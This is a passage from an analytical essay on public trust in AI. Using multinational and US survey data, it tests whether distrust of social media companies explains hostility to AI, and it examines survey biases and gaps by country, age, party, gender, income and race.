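Another Edelman survey, *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), covered Brazil, China, Germany, the UK and the United States in October 2025. Edelman's *Familiarity Breeds Trust in AI* reported that more than two-thirds of Brazilians and Chinese said they trusted AI. In *Trust is the missing ingredient in the AI boom*, the firm's chief executive, Edelman (2025), wrote that 54% of Chinese respondents embraced the growing use of AI and 10% rejected it, while 17% of Americans embraced it and 49% rejected it.

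### Three ratings from the same people

Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues (2026), in *User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries*, asked the same people about both AI and platforms in autumn 2024. Their 11,259 participants rated three things from 1 ("I do not trust at all") to 7 ("I trust completely"):

- AI in general;
- tech companies developing AI, with OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and IBM as examples;
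- the social media giants, with Meta, Alphabet (Google's owner) and X as examples.

The table gives the average ratings, along with the firm that recruited each country's participants.

| Country | AI | Companies developing AI | Social media giants | Recruiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 4.55 | 4.59 | 4.03 | Dynata |
| South Africa | 4.45 | 4.37 | 3.76 | Dynata |
| Japan | 3.81 | 3.93 | 3.45 | Dynata |
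| Portugal | 3.79 | 3.84 | 3.32 | Dynata |
| Australia | 3.45 | 3.64 | 3.10 | Dynata |
| United States | 3.42 | 3.44 | 3.02 | Dynata |
| Finland | 3.37 | 3.21 | 2.86 | Norstat |
| Italy | 3.28 | 3.16 | 2.73 | Norstat |
| Poland | 3.22 | 3.16 | 2.86 | Norstat |
| France | 3.19 | 3.15 | 2.74 | Norstat |
| Germany | 3.14 | 3.06 | 2.46 | Norstat |
| Ireland | 3.01 | 2.97 | 2.45 | Norstat |

Participants in every country trusted large social media companies least. The gap in trust between those companies and AI ranged from 0.35 points in Australia to 0.69 in South Africa. This is good evidence that people in very different places distinguish social media companies from AI and from the companies that develop it. The true difference in trust between the two kinds of company may be larger than the table shows, because Google was listed as an example of both.

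In the same 2024 ratings, participants scored AI and its makers about equally, whereas a Euronews headline said that people trust the makers even less than AI. The makers scored slightly higher than AI in five of the twelve countries, including the United States, and slightly lower in the other seven. The difference was never more than 0.19 points.

Countries that trusted AI more also trusted the social media giants more. The correlation between the two columns works out as follows:

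1. Average each column. The twelve countries' mean is 3.56 for AI and 3.07 for the social media giants.
2. Find how far each country lies from those means. Brazil is 0.99 above the first and 0.96 above the second, while Germany is 0.42 below the first and 0.61 below the second.
3. Multiply each country's two differences together and add up the twelve results, which gives 2.65.
4. Square the differences and add them up separately for each column, which gives 2.76 and 2.68. Then divide:

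2.65 / √(2.76 × 2.68) ≈ 0.97.

Brazil and South Africa account for about 60% of the 2.65, but they don't create the whole relationship, since the other ten countries still have a correlation of 0.96.

*Relatedness and positive attitudes drive trust in AI and its developers* (2026), Tampere University's press release for the study, describes public perceptions of companies as "becoming increasingly intertwined with trust in AI itself". A correlation of 0.97 does suggest that the two are intertwined, but a single survey can't show that they are becoming more so. There are also stronger reasons to be wary of the correlation.

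### Why the correlation is weak evidence of spillover

Twelve countries are too few for an analyst to adjust for wealth, age and everything else that differs between countries such as Brazil and Ireland. Chance is a smaller problem, because if the twelve were a random sample of the world's countries, the true correlation would probably lie between about 0.90 and 0.99.

One such difference is how the researchers recruited participants. Norstat recruited in six countries and Dynata in the other six, and every Norstat country scored lower than every Dynata country on all three questions. All the Norstat countries are European, so this may be a difference between Europe and elsewhere, although Portugal, the only European country where Dynata recruited, rated AI half a point higher than Italy did. The Norstat participants were also older, with average ages of 49 to 52, compared with 37 to 47 in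 the Dynata countries. Within each group of six, trust in AI and trust in the social media giants are still highly correlated (0.83 for Norstat and 0.98 for Dynata), so recruitment can't be the whole explanation.

National habits in answering surveys could distort the correlation more. Suppose that people in all twelve countries had the same opinions, equivalent to scores of 3.0 for AI and 2.5 for the social media giants. If Brazilians habitually scored everything 1.5 points higher than the Irish, and the other countries fell in between, the two columns would correlate perfectly even though nobody's view of Facebook had affected their view of AI.

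The study allows a rough check on whether Brazilians simply agree more readily with survey statements. Participants also responded to three statements about feeling competent with technology. The one quoted in the paper is a complaint, "Using the new technologies has made me feel insecure about my abilities". People who readily agree with anything should agree with complaints too. If all three statements were complaints, and a high score means feeling competent, average agreement with them was about 2.7 out of 7 in Brazil and 2.2 in Ireland. The difference is half a point, whereas Brazilians rated AI 1.5 points higher. On these assumptions, a habit of agreeing would explain perhaps a third of the gap in AI ratings.

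Japanese respondents may instead tend to choose the middle of the scale. Their ratings of AI varied less than any other country's. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who cautiously pick 4 raise the average if firmer answers would mostly be 2 or 3. Edelman counts only the top four points of a nine-point scale as trust, so someone who cautiously picks 5 counts as not trusting. The same caution could help explain why Japan ranks third of twelve countries for trust in AI but last of 28 for trust in institutions.

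The study also left out many of the people most likely to distrust technology, because participants had to use at least one smart technology every day, such as a chatbot, a voice assistant, a smartwatch or a robot vacuum cleaner. The sample probably wouldn't include a German who has left Facebook and refuses to try ChatGPT, or a Brazilian who can't afford any of these devices.

A link between countries, even if real, does not have to hold between individuals. Cvetkovic and colleagues did not publish the correlation between individuals' trust in AI and their trust in the social media giants, but they tested how well favourable attitudes to AI predicted each kind of trust. People who agreed more with statements such as "There are many beneficial applications of Artificial Intelligence" trusted AI more in every country, by 0.21 to 0.41 standard deviations for each standard deviation of attitude.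 They also trusted the social media giants more in eight countries, but by only 0.11 to 0.23. In Finland, Germany, Ireland and Portugal, there was no reliable link between attitudes to AI and trust in the social media giants.

These figures would be higher without the study's adjustments for age, confidence with AI and other characteristics. Still, they suggest that Germans' views of AI are only weakly related to their trust in Meta.

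One result in the study may reflect spillover, though of trust rather than distrust. In all twelve countries, people who felt that new technology had brought them closer to others had more trust in AI, its makers and the social media giants. Cvetkovic and colleagues suggest that using AI is a group phenomenon, in which belonging makes people feel safe. But the technologies that bring people closer to their friends are mostly messaging apps and social networks, so good experiences with platforms may have carried over to AI. A habit of agreeing with survey statements could also produce this result, because the example statement about closeness is favourable, while the examples for the two weaker predictors, autonomy and competence, are complaints.

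*Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) analyses a larger survey, of 30,994 internet users in 35 countries in summer 2023. Participants said whether they would use an AI companion for daily tasks, discuss a minor mental health problem with a chatbot, let an AI teach their child or accept a diagnosis from an AI doctor. Individuals' trust in online information was the strongest predictor of all four answers, ahead of loneliness, anxiety and satisfaction with life.

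This result fits spillover quite well, because much of what people see online reaches them through platforms. But "information you see online" also includes newspapers and hospital websites, and a person can doubt what strangers post on Facebook without doubting the company's motives. Countries also still differed by nearly 30 percentage points in their willingness to hand these roles to AI after the researchers adjusted for trust in online information and the other predictors.

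### Growth and expected gains

People may welcome AI where they expect the future to be better than the present. According to Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025), excitement about AI seems tied to economic outlook.

Edelman's and Laughlin's figures have 22 countries in common. Across them, net trust in ChatGPT correlates at 0.83 with the share of people who think the next generation will be better off, and at 0.64 with trust in institutions. More optimistic countries also tend to trust institutions more. Among countries with similar trust in institutions, the more optimistic ones still trust ChatGPT more (a partial correlation of about 0.70), but trust in institutions makes almost no difference among equally optimistic countries (about −0.1). Hope for the future therefore seems to explain more of the pattern than a general willingness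 to trust does.

Expectations of AI differ in the same direction. In Edelman's five-country poll, 36% of low-income Chinese respondents thought generative AI would leave people like them behind rather than benefit them. The figure was higher even among high-income respondents in the UK (38%), Germany (40%) and the United States (47%). In Brazil it was 33% for the low-income group and 22% for the high-income group. People's own circumstances alone cannot easily explain distrust of AI, because low-income Chinese respondents were more hopeful than high-income American ones.

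Reported benefits differ too. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that 82% of people surveyed in emerging economies said they had seen benefits from AI, compared with 65% in advanced ones. Half of those surveyed in emerging economies had received some training in AI, compared with 32% in advanced economies. A worker in Lagos who uses a chatbot to write better English has a reason to like it, regardless of her opinion of Facebook.

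Optimism corresponds less closely to changes in trust within a country than to differences in trust between countries. The share of Indians who thought the next generation would be better off fell by 13 points in a year, but ChatGPT's net trust in India rose by almost ten points. In Australia, optimism rose by five points while ChatGPT's net trust fell by 6.5. Yankouskaya and colleagues also found that optimism about one's own future had only a small effect on willingness to rely on AI. Optimism may therefore be a proxy for something that changes slowly, such as a younger population or a generation's experience of new technology arriving along with higher incomes.

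### Government and regulation

People might trust AI more where they trust the government to control it. In Chen and Wen's Taiwanese study, for example, trust in AI scientists was linked more strongly to trust in government than to trust in corporations.

China and the United Arab Emirates have the highest trust in institutions in Edelman's survey, but the Chinese answers are hard to interpret. Jones links China's growing trust in technology companies to the country's tight control of information and limited press freedom. Some Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticise powerful companies in a survey. Edelman left several questions out of its Chinese questionnaire, including one on how well the government was helping people who distrust each other. But fear of the authorities can't explain why Brazilians trust ChatGPT three times as much as Americans do.

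Strict rules don't seem to produce trust by themselves. All seven EU countries in the study by Cvetkovic and colleagues share the same data protection law, and people in six of them rated the social media giants lower than Americans did, although the United States has no general federal privacy law. Norstat recruited participants in those six countries and Dynata in the United States, which may explain part of the difference. In 2018 Brazil passed a law much like the EU's, and Brazilians gave the companies the highest rating of all. The EU may have passed strict laws partly because Europeans already distrusted the companies.

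Demand for AI regulation is also widespread in both trusting and distrusting countries. Melbourne Business School reports that majorities in almost all the countries surveyed endorsed every form of AI regulation it asked about. Overall, 87% of respondents wanted laws against AI-generated misinformation and expected social media and media companies to check facts more thoroughly. People in trusting countries may therefore recognise the problems of social media and still feel positive about AI.

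People can trust their government without trusting its use of AI. OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* reports that most people remain sceptical of AI in public services. Pew asked the same people in its survey about AI and about their own country's ability to regulate it, so an analyst could check whether, within each country, those who trust their government to regulate AI worry about it less.

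### Domestic and foreign companies

Facebook, Google and ChatGPT are all American, so people elsewhere might distrust them as foreign. Edelman found that people everywhere trusted companies from their own country more than foreign ones, as the table shows.

| Country | Trust companies from own country | Trust foreign companies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 90% | 73% | 17 |
| UK | 68% | 43% | 25 |
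| Germany | 63% | 34% | 29 |
| United States | 60% | 44% | 16 |
| Brazil | 60% | 53% | 7 |
| Japan | 58% | 29% | 29 |

In India the difference was 15 points, according to Campaign Asia's *Foreign companies lose trust edge as APAC turns inward, Edelman finds*.

Foreign ownership does not appear to be the main cause of distrust. Americans trust ChatGPT slightly less than Germans do, even though an American company makes it. Brazilians and Indians rely on American platforms and AI, and they trust ChatGPT far more than Americans do. The Chinese trust foreign companies more than Americans trust American ones, so China's high ratings can't come only from having its own companies.

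Ownership also matters in China because the government blocks Facebook, Google's search engine and X, so the platforms people know best are Chinese ones such as WeChat and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Chinese and American respondents who rate "social media" are therefore judging different companies with different records. Cvetkovic and colleagues partly avoided this problem by naming the same American companies in every country, but they did not survey China.

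Google's popularity in Japan may have helped its AI chatbot, Gemini. Only 29% of Japanese people trust foreign companies in general, but Google Search is the most trusted brand Morning Consult tracks there, ahead of Panasonic and Toyota. Laughlin thinks this gives Gemini an advantage and may help explain its rapid growth. But ChatGPT gained users just as quickly and has the same net trust in Japan, even though OpenAI had no older product for people to like. If Google's reputation helped Gemini, it only helped it catch up with ChatGPT.

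People may become more suspicious of foreign companies for political reasons. Atte Oksanen, one of the twelve-country study's lead researchers, said in its press release that recent changes in global politics had shown Europe's need for reliable alternatives of its own. A German who agrees may distrust both Facebook and ChatGPT because they are American. That would link distrust of technology companies to distrust of AI even among people who have no complaint about social media.

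### Scandals and news coverage

The explanation closest to the spillover claim is that countries have had different experiences of platform scandals. If it were right, countries equally affected by the same scandal should now have similar opinions of AI. The Cambridge Analytica affair allows a rough comparison. In April 2018, Facebook estimated that the consultancy might have obtained the data of about 1.2 million people in the Philippines and 310,000 in Australia, roughly 1% of each population. In 2026, ChatGPT's net trust was +44 in the Philippines and +7 in Australia.

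Hearing about the misuse of data may affect trust more than having one's own data taken. The scandal dominated American and British news for weeks, and perhaps Filipinos heard less of it or cared less. No cross-national survey in this field has measured how much coverage of platform scandals people saw, so this part of the explanation is untested.

Laughlin observes that distrust of AI is concentrated in rich English-speaking countries. ChatGPT's net trust averages 9.7 in the United States, the UK, Canada and Australia, about 30 points below the average elsewhere. These countries share a language and many of the same critics of technology, whose warnings spread easily between them.

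Language can't fully explain these differences, though. Sweden (+10.5) and the Netherlands (+10.0) trust ChatGPT as little as the English-speaking group does. Cvetkovic and colleagues surveyed both Ireland and South Africa in English, yet Ireland came last for trust in AI and South Africa came second. The Dutch survey that found news coverage had no effect on opinions of ChatGPT also comes from one of the least trusting countries.

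### Who is missing from the samples?

Online surveys reach nearly everyone in Germany but miss many people in Nigeria or India. The people they reach in poorer countries tend to be younger, richer and more urban than the population as a whole, which probably makes these countries look more trusting than they are.

Suppose that 60% of a poorer country's adults are online, and that 70% of them trust AI, compared with 40% of those who are offline. An online survey would report 70%, but the true figure would be

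0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% = 58%.

If 40% trust AI in a rich country where almost everyone is online, the survey would show a gap of 30 points between the two countries when the real gap is 18. In this example, the people missing from the survey exaggerate the difference but don't create it.

Even among the people Edelman surveyed online, trust in institutions was 26 points higher in the richest quarter than in the poorest in both Indonesia and Nigeria. A survey that includes too few poor Nigerians is therefore likely to overstate Nigerians' trust in institutions, and quite possibly their trust in AI. Face-to-face interviews, which Pew uses in some poorer countries, reach more people who are offline.

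People's confidence in their own skills is another reason for caution. In the Melbourne study, 64% of people in emerging economies said they were literate in AI, compared with 46% in advanced ones. Cvetkovic and colleagues found that people in Brazil and South Africa were the most confident about learning to use AI, averaging about 29 out of 35, compared with 23 in Finland and 21 in Japan. Yet Brazil and South Africa rank last of the twelve countries on the International Monetary Fund's index of readiness for AI, which covers skills, infrastructure and laws. They score 0.50, compared with 0.76 for Finland and 0.73 for Japan. Either the surveys reached unusually skilled Brazilians and South Africans, or people there rated their own skills generously, as they may have rated AI and Facebook.

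## Which groups within a country carry distrust of platforms over to AI?

Comparing groups within one country avoids some of the problems of comparing countries such as Brazil and Ireland, because everyone answers the same questions and has lived through the same scandals. In the United States, the groups that distrust platforms most are often not the ones that distrust AI most, though they should tend to be if distrust of platforms spills over to AI.

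A mismatch of this kind limits the claim but doesn't refute it. If men and women distrust Facebook equally, for example, spillover could still make both more hostile to AI, but it couldn't explain why women are more hostile than men unless women carry more of their distrust over to AI.

### Young adults turned against AI late

Older Americans were the first to worry about AI. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the share of each age group who were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use.

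| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Until 2025, people under 30 were the least concerned age group. In 2026, only people over 65 were more concerned than they were. Concern among people aged 50 to 64 had been falling since 2023.

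The Bentley University survey shows the same late shift. The share of 18- to 29-year-olds who thought AI did more harm than good was 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026, and Gallup found that no other age group had a larger rise over the last year. Their trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in that year, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Gallup also surveys Gen Z, the generation now in their teens and twenties, for the Walton Family Foundation. According to Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026), the share who felt excited about AI fell from 36% to 22% in a year, and the share who felt hopeful fell from 27% to 18%. The share who felt angry rose nine points to 31%, Fortune (2026) reported.

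In *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that 48% of people under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 35% of people aged 65 and over. Part of that gap comes from the 21% of older people who weren't sure. Unfamiliarity can't be the reason younger people were more pessimistic, because 66% of them used chatbots in February 2026, compared with 23% of the older group.

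Young adults lost confidence in the platforms much earlier. Between 2018 and 2021, confidence in Amazon, Facebook and Google fell most among the youngest fifth of Americans. In the Grinnell College poll of October 2023, under-35s were the most likely to say technology companies had too much influence and the most hopeful about AI. So for several years, the age group most disillusioned with the companies was the least worried about AI. Young adults were the last age group to turn against AI in 2023, when they should have led the change if distrust of platforms carried over automatically.

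### Social media or the job market?

It is still plausible, as a weaker version of the claim, that growing up with social media left young adults ready to believe the worst of AI once something gave them a reason to. Some of their worries resemble complaints about social media. Brookings cites a survey in which 61% of young adults thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively and 58% thought it would make meaningful relationships harder to form, both about 20 points higher than among people aged 65 and over.

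But a childhood doesn't change from one year to the next, and neither, much, does the membership of an age group. In a year about a twelfth of the 18-to-29s turn 30 and a new twelfth turn 18. Suppose that nobody else had changed their mind between 2025 and 2026, that those who left were typical, and that every newcomer was worried about AI. Pew's figure would have risen from 47% to

11/12 × 47% + 1/12 × 100% ≈ 51%.

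The figure rose to 55%. Chance may explain some of the increase, since polls include few people in each age group, but Gallup's 11-point rise is too large to come only from people newly entering the age group. Many young adults who had already grown up with social media must have changed their minds about AI within a year.

Over the same year, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds in Gallup's survey who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75%, and the share who thought it would increase them fell from 14% to 5%. Most of the 2,040 Americans aged 18 to 29 surveyed in the autumn 2025 Harvard Youth Poll feared that AI would take their jobs (Estrada, 2025).

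In McClain and Park's figures, the share expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs rose between 2024 and 2026 by 12 points among under-30s, eight among people aged 30 to 49, five among those 65 and over, and three among those aged 50 to 64. Concern about AI changed in the same order: it rose 16 points among under-30s and four among people aged 30 to 49, was flat among those 65 and over, and fell nine among those aged 50 to 64. This is what you'd expect if the job market drove the recent change in concern, though four groups are too few to prove much. Fear for jobs clearly doesn't explain all concern about AI, because people 65 and over are the most concerned and the least likely to expect job losses.

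Teenagers have grown up with social media at least as much as 25-year-olds have, and about one in five are on TikTok and YouTube almost constantly, but few are looking for a career yet. According to Pew Research Center, more of them expect AI to affect their own lives positively than negatively, whereas among adults under 30, 37% expect a negative effect on themselves and 20% a positive one. This difference suggests that the job market explains young adults' more negative view, though teenagers may be more hopeful about their futures in general, and the drop in excitement that Gallup found in Gen Z included teenagers.

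Young people may overestimate how much AI has damaged their job prospects. Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) surveyed 1,075 people aged 18 to 34 and found that 27% believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI, which is more than research on job losses suggests. Fortune (2026) reported that nearly 60% of hiring managers use AI as an excuse for layoffs and hiring freezes. A graduate whose rejection letter mentions AI cannot check whether it was the real reason. Fortune also reported that some economists partly blame the weak entry-level job market on employers hiring too many people in 2021.

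General distrust may also be a factor. In the Axios poll, 48% called the economy poor, 78% said it would be difficult to find a job, and more people trusted neither party to lower the cost of living than trusted either one. Cyrus Beschloss, head of the polling firm Generation Lab, said of AI that "it's easy to point to one faceless thing as the cause". *America, meet your alienated youth* (Lichtenberg, 2025) described a similar distrust of institutions in the Harvard poll.

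To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow people from school into work. They could measure 17-year-olds' social media use, opinion of platforms and trust in other institutions, then interview them again at 23. By then, some will be nurses or electricians, and others will be competing with AI for junior jobs in programming or design. If the job market is the cause, mainly the second group should have turned against AI. If social media is the cause, those who distrusted platforms at 17 should have turned against AI whatever job they took. If both are causes, the would-be programmers and designers who distrusted platforms at 17 should be the most hostile to AI.

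Outside the United States, older people were still particularly likely to be more concerned than excited about AI in spring 2025, according to the 25-country study *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025). But *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (The Next Web, 2026) describes a European Commission survey in which younger workers, along with poorer and less educated ones, were the most afraid that AI would displace them.

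### How young adults rate AI executives

If young people held Facebook's record against its AI, they should distrust Mark Zuckerberg on AI more than they distrust people who have never run a social network. In August 2026, CNBC and Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted each of nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* gives the shares who did not:

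| Leader | Company | Don't trust |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Karp | Palantir | 81% |
| Peter Thiel | Palantir | 79% |
| Sundar Pichai | Alphabet | 75% |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | 75% |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | About 70% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | About 70% |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | About 70% |
| Elon Musk | SpaceX | About 70% |
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | 65% |

Zuckerberg's ratings were about the same as those of Huang, whose company makes chips. The worst ratings went to the leaders of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies, police forces and immigration agencies.

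This gives little support to the idea that young people single out platform companies, but the poll question was crude. TechSpot reported that 35% trusted Nadella, which together with the 65% who didn't makes 100%, so respondents apparently had no "don't know" option and had to say whether they trusted even people they had never heard of. The narrow range of scores also suggests that many people were rating technology billionaires as a type. In the same poll, 45% expected AI to have a negative effect on their careers and 10% a positive one, so resentment over jobs could lower every executive's score, whatever his company had done.

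### Republicans and Democrats changed places

In 2025 technology executives grew closer to Donald Trump's administration. Zuckerberg, Pichai and Musk attended the inauguration in January, Musk then led a federal cost-cutting drive, and Altman announced a huge data-centre project at the White House.

Until then, Democrats had been friendlier to AI than Republicans. In April 2023, 47% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans trusted AI companies to do the right thing, according to Tech Brew's *US adults aren't sure if they trust the AI industry*. The table shows how opinion in each party has moved since. The first row comes from *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025), and the others come from *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (Pew Research Center, 2026).

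| Opinion | Years | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 2023 to 2025 | 59% to 50% | 46% to 51% |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 to 2026 | 60% to 53% | 59% to 65% |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI | 2024 to 2026 | 70% to 61% | 54% to 74% |

The parties moved in opposite directions on every question, which is consistent with people judging AI companies by the companies' political allies. But the largest change was in confidence in the government, which Democrats lost when Trump took office, much as Republicans had distrusted the government under Joe Biden. Some of Democrats' annoyance with AI companies may be part of the same reaction. Deseret News (2025) reported that Democrats' trust in technology companies fell sharply between 2024 and 2025, as did their trust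 in the police, the military and newspapers.

The executives' politics also can't explain most of the rise in Democrats' concern about AI, which grew 15 points between 2021 and 2023, before any of this happened, and only five points in the next two years. The Harris Poll (2026) now finds that technology companies have a better reputation among Republicans than among Democrats, and dates the start of that reversal to 2024.

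Gallup found that only 35% of Republicans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly in 2026, down from 41% in 2025. This was the largest drop of any political group, but Republicans were still the most likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly. They also had more confidence than Democrats in large technology companies in June 2026, according to Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low*.

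### Facebook and AI companies, side by side

The most useful data on party differences come from the Marquette Law School Poll (2026), which asked the same 1,514 adults in June about both Facebook and companies developing AI. These two had the lowest ratings of the 18 institutions in the poll. The table shows net confidence (the share with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence, minus the share with very little or none).

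| Group | Facebook | AI companies | Business leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | −67 | −36 | −5 |
| Independents | −61 | −54 | −41 |
| Democrats | −66 | −56 | −38 |
| Trust the federal government always or most of the time | −32 | 0 | +24 |
| Trust it only some of the time | −71 | −52 | −27 |
| Never trust it | −78 | −74 | −59 |

Republicans and Democrats have almost equally low confidence in Facebook, but Democrats rate AI companies 20 points lower than Republicans do. Distrust of Facebook can't account for that gap by itself. Either Democrats carry more of that distrust over to AI, or they have other reasons to distrust AI companies. An analyst could use Marquette's data to help decide between these explanations by checking whether confidence in Facebook predicts confidence in AI companies more strongly among Democrats than among Republicans.

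For now, the "other reasons" explanation looks more likely. The parties differ by 33 points on business leaders, so in this respect opinions of AI companies look more like opinions of business than opinions of Facebook.

The lower half of the table shows how much ratings depend on general distrust. People who never trust the government rate AI companies nearly as badly as Facebook, while those who usually trust it rate AI companies 32 points higher than Facebook. Confidence in AI companies varies by 74 points with trust in government, compared with 46 points for Facebook. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to trust the current government, so some of this variation reflects party.

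### Censorship and concentrated wealth

The two parties' complaints about platforms may not apply equally well to AI. Many Republicans object that platforms censor conservatives. Chatbots don't host users' posts, but they can give slanted answers, and the complaint about AI has taken that form. In July 2025, Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in the federal government.

The companies had already tried to address Republicans' complaint about censorship. Musk restored Trump's Twitter account in 2022, and Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its American fact-checking programme. Republicans' net confidence in Facebook was still −67 in June 2026. It may have been even lower before, but either censorship wasn't their only complaint or such concessions don't restore trust quickly.

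Resentment of concentrated wealth applies directly to AI companies. The Harris Poll attributes Democrats' growing scepticism largely to fears about jobs, economic disruption and a few companies holding too much technological power. The Washington Times (2026) reported from the same research that 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages. Someone who has never used Facebook can object to Nvidia's or OpenAI's power on these grounds, so some of the apparent spillover among Democrats may be a single opinion about rich companies that applies to both platforms and AI companies.

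Grok would make a good test of whether people's reasons for distrusting platforms affect which AI they trust. Musk promotes it as an alternative to politically correct chatbots, and he is among the richest people in the world. People who distrust platforms because of censorship should trust Grok more than ChatGPT, while those who object to the owners' wealth should not. A pollster would only have to ask people who distrust Facebook for their main reason, then ask how much they trust each chatbot.

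In May 2024, before the executives changed sides, being a Republican or a Democrat made no reliable difference to support for AI among people with similar experience of AI tools, similar views of science and similar willingness to give "the innovators of Silicon Valley" a free hand, according to Palm and colleagues. In the same analysis, each extra point of agreement, on a seven-point scale, that these innovators should have freedom went with 0.38 points more support for developing AI. Such agreement isn't the same as trust, but it is closer to an opinion of the industry than party is.

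### Women

Women are the clearest exception to the spillover claim. Men and women hardly differed in their opinion of large technology companies in both the Grinnell poll and the 2018–2021 confidence poll, but they differ a good deal on AI. In Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026), 43% of women and 36% of men expected AI to affect society negatively, while 11% of women and 22% of men expected a positive effect. Women were also more likely to think AI was advancing too quickly (68% to 58%).

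In February 2026, women remained more negative about AI than men, although nearly equal shares had used a chatbot (50% of men and 47% of women). Two years earlier, when the shares were 39% and 28%, differences in experience could have explained the gap in attitudes. Men were still more likely to use chatbots daily (27% to 20%), but Pew has also found differences between the sexes among AI experts, for whom lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation.

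Palm and colleagues also found that, with use of AI tools and views of Silicon Valley held constant, women scored 0.36 points lower than men on support for AI's development and 0.27 points higher on concern about its possible effects. The gap in support is about as large as the difference associated with one point in opinion of Silicon Valley's innovators. A lower opinion of the industry therefore doesn't seem to explain why women are warier of AI.

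Poushter and colleagues also found women more likely to be concerned across their 25 countries, so an explanation based only on American companies or politics would be too narrow.

### Income and education

The widest gap is between income groups. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 59% of Americans with household incomes below $50,000 thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, compared with 30% of those above $200,000. The education gap was smaller, with 48% of people without a four-year degree and 36% of graduates expecting more harm than good.

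Richer people also use AI more and say they know more about it. Quinnipiac's tables allow a rough check on how much this matters, using a question about how often people can trust the information AI generates. Of those who used AI tools very often, 7% answered "hardly ever". The figure was 13% for those who used them sometimes, 22% for those who rarely did and 42% for those who never did. If these rates held at every income, the mix of users and non-users in the poorest group would produce

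0.10 × 7% + 0.20 × 13% + 0.28 × 22% + 0.42 × 42% ≈ 27%.

For the richest group, the same calculation gives about 17%. Differences in use would therefore create a gap of ten points, but the actual gap is 21 points. The table repeats the calculation for education, sex, and how much people said they knew about AI.

| Who more often answered "hardly ever" | Real gap | Gap expected from use alone | Gap expected from knowledge alone |
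|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes under $50,000, compared with over $200,000 | 21 points | 10 | 8 |
| No four-year degree, compared with a degree | 13 points | 3 | 5 |
| Women, compared with men | 4 points | 1 | 1 |

Differences in AI use could account for about half of the income gap, but much less of the education gap. These estimates are probably too high, because people who trust AI for other reasons are more likely to use it. The question is also about whether AI gives reliable answers, not about anyone's motives, and distrust of platforms should affect people's views of motives more.

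The income gap shrinks further when researchers control for more factors. Palm and colleagues found no reliable link between income and either support for AI or seeing more benefits than risks, and people with higher incomes were slightly more concerned about specific uses. More educated people remained more favourable, though no less concerned.

Quinnipiac didn't ask its respondents about platforms when it asked them about AI, so its results can't be used to test for spillover by income. It did ask about something close to the complaint about concentrated wealth. Only 5% of Americans thought the people and organisations leading AI's development represented their interests, while 37% thought they didn't and 54% said they didn't know enough to say. Poor people can suspect that the gains from AI will go to others even if they have no grievance against Facebook.

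Poushter and colleagues also found that people with less education and people who used the internet less often were more likely to be concerned about AI. The finding on internet use fits the spillover claim badly, because someone who rarely goes online has had less chance to develop distrust by using Facebook or TikTok. But some may stay offline because they distrust these companies, and others may have picked up the distrust from the news.

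### Race and ethnicity

Asian Americans are the only large racial or ethnic group in which more people expect AI to affect them positively than negatively (41% to 20%). In *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) also asked about society as a whole:

| Group | Negative effect on society | Positive effect | Not sure | Use chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
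| White | 43% | 15% | 12% | 46% |
| Hispanic | 36% | 18% | 18% | 49% |
| Black | 35% | 15% | 18% | 49% |
| Asian | 24% | 30% | 8% | 70% |

The figures for Asian adults, which cover only those who speak English, stand out even after Gottfried and colleagues account for sex, age, income and education. They did not account for AI use, which may matter because 47% of Asian adults use chatbots every day, about twice the share in any other group. Palm and colleagues did hold use constant and found no difference between white Americans and everyone else. But they combined Asian, Black and Hispanic respondents, whose opinions differ, which could easily have hidden a difference between white Americans and one of these groups.

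Between 2018 and 2021, white and Asian Americans lost more confidence in Amazon, Facebook and Google than Black and Hispanic Americans did. White Americans are now the most negative about AI, which fits the claim that distrust of platforms spills over to AI. But Asian Americans, who also lost confidence in the platforms, are the most hopeful about AI. If their distrust of platforms lowers their opinion of AI, something else outweighs it, perhaps daily use or better prospects at work.

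## How much of the hostility to AI has other causes?

Women are warier of AI than men are but don't distrust the big platforms any more than men do, so at least some of the hostility to AI must have a cause other than distrust of the platforms. An economist, an OpenAI executive and a critic of the industry have each tried to explain the hostility.

In June 2026 Krugman gave five explanations, which he thinks reinforce one another:

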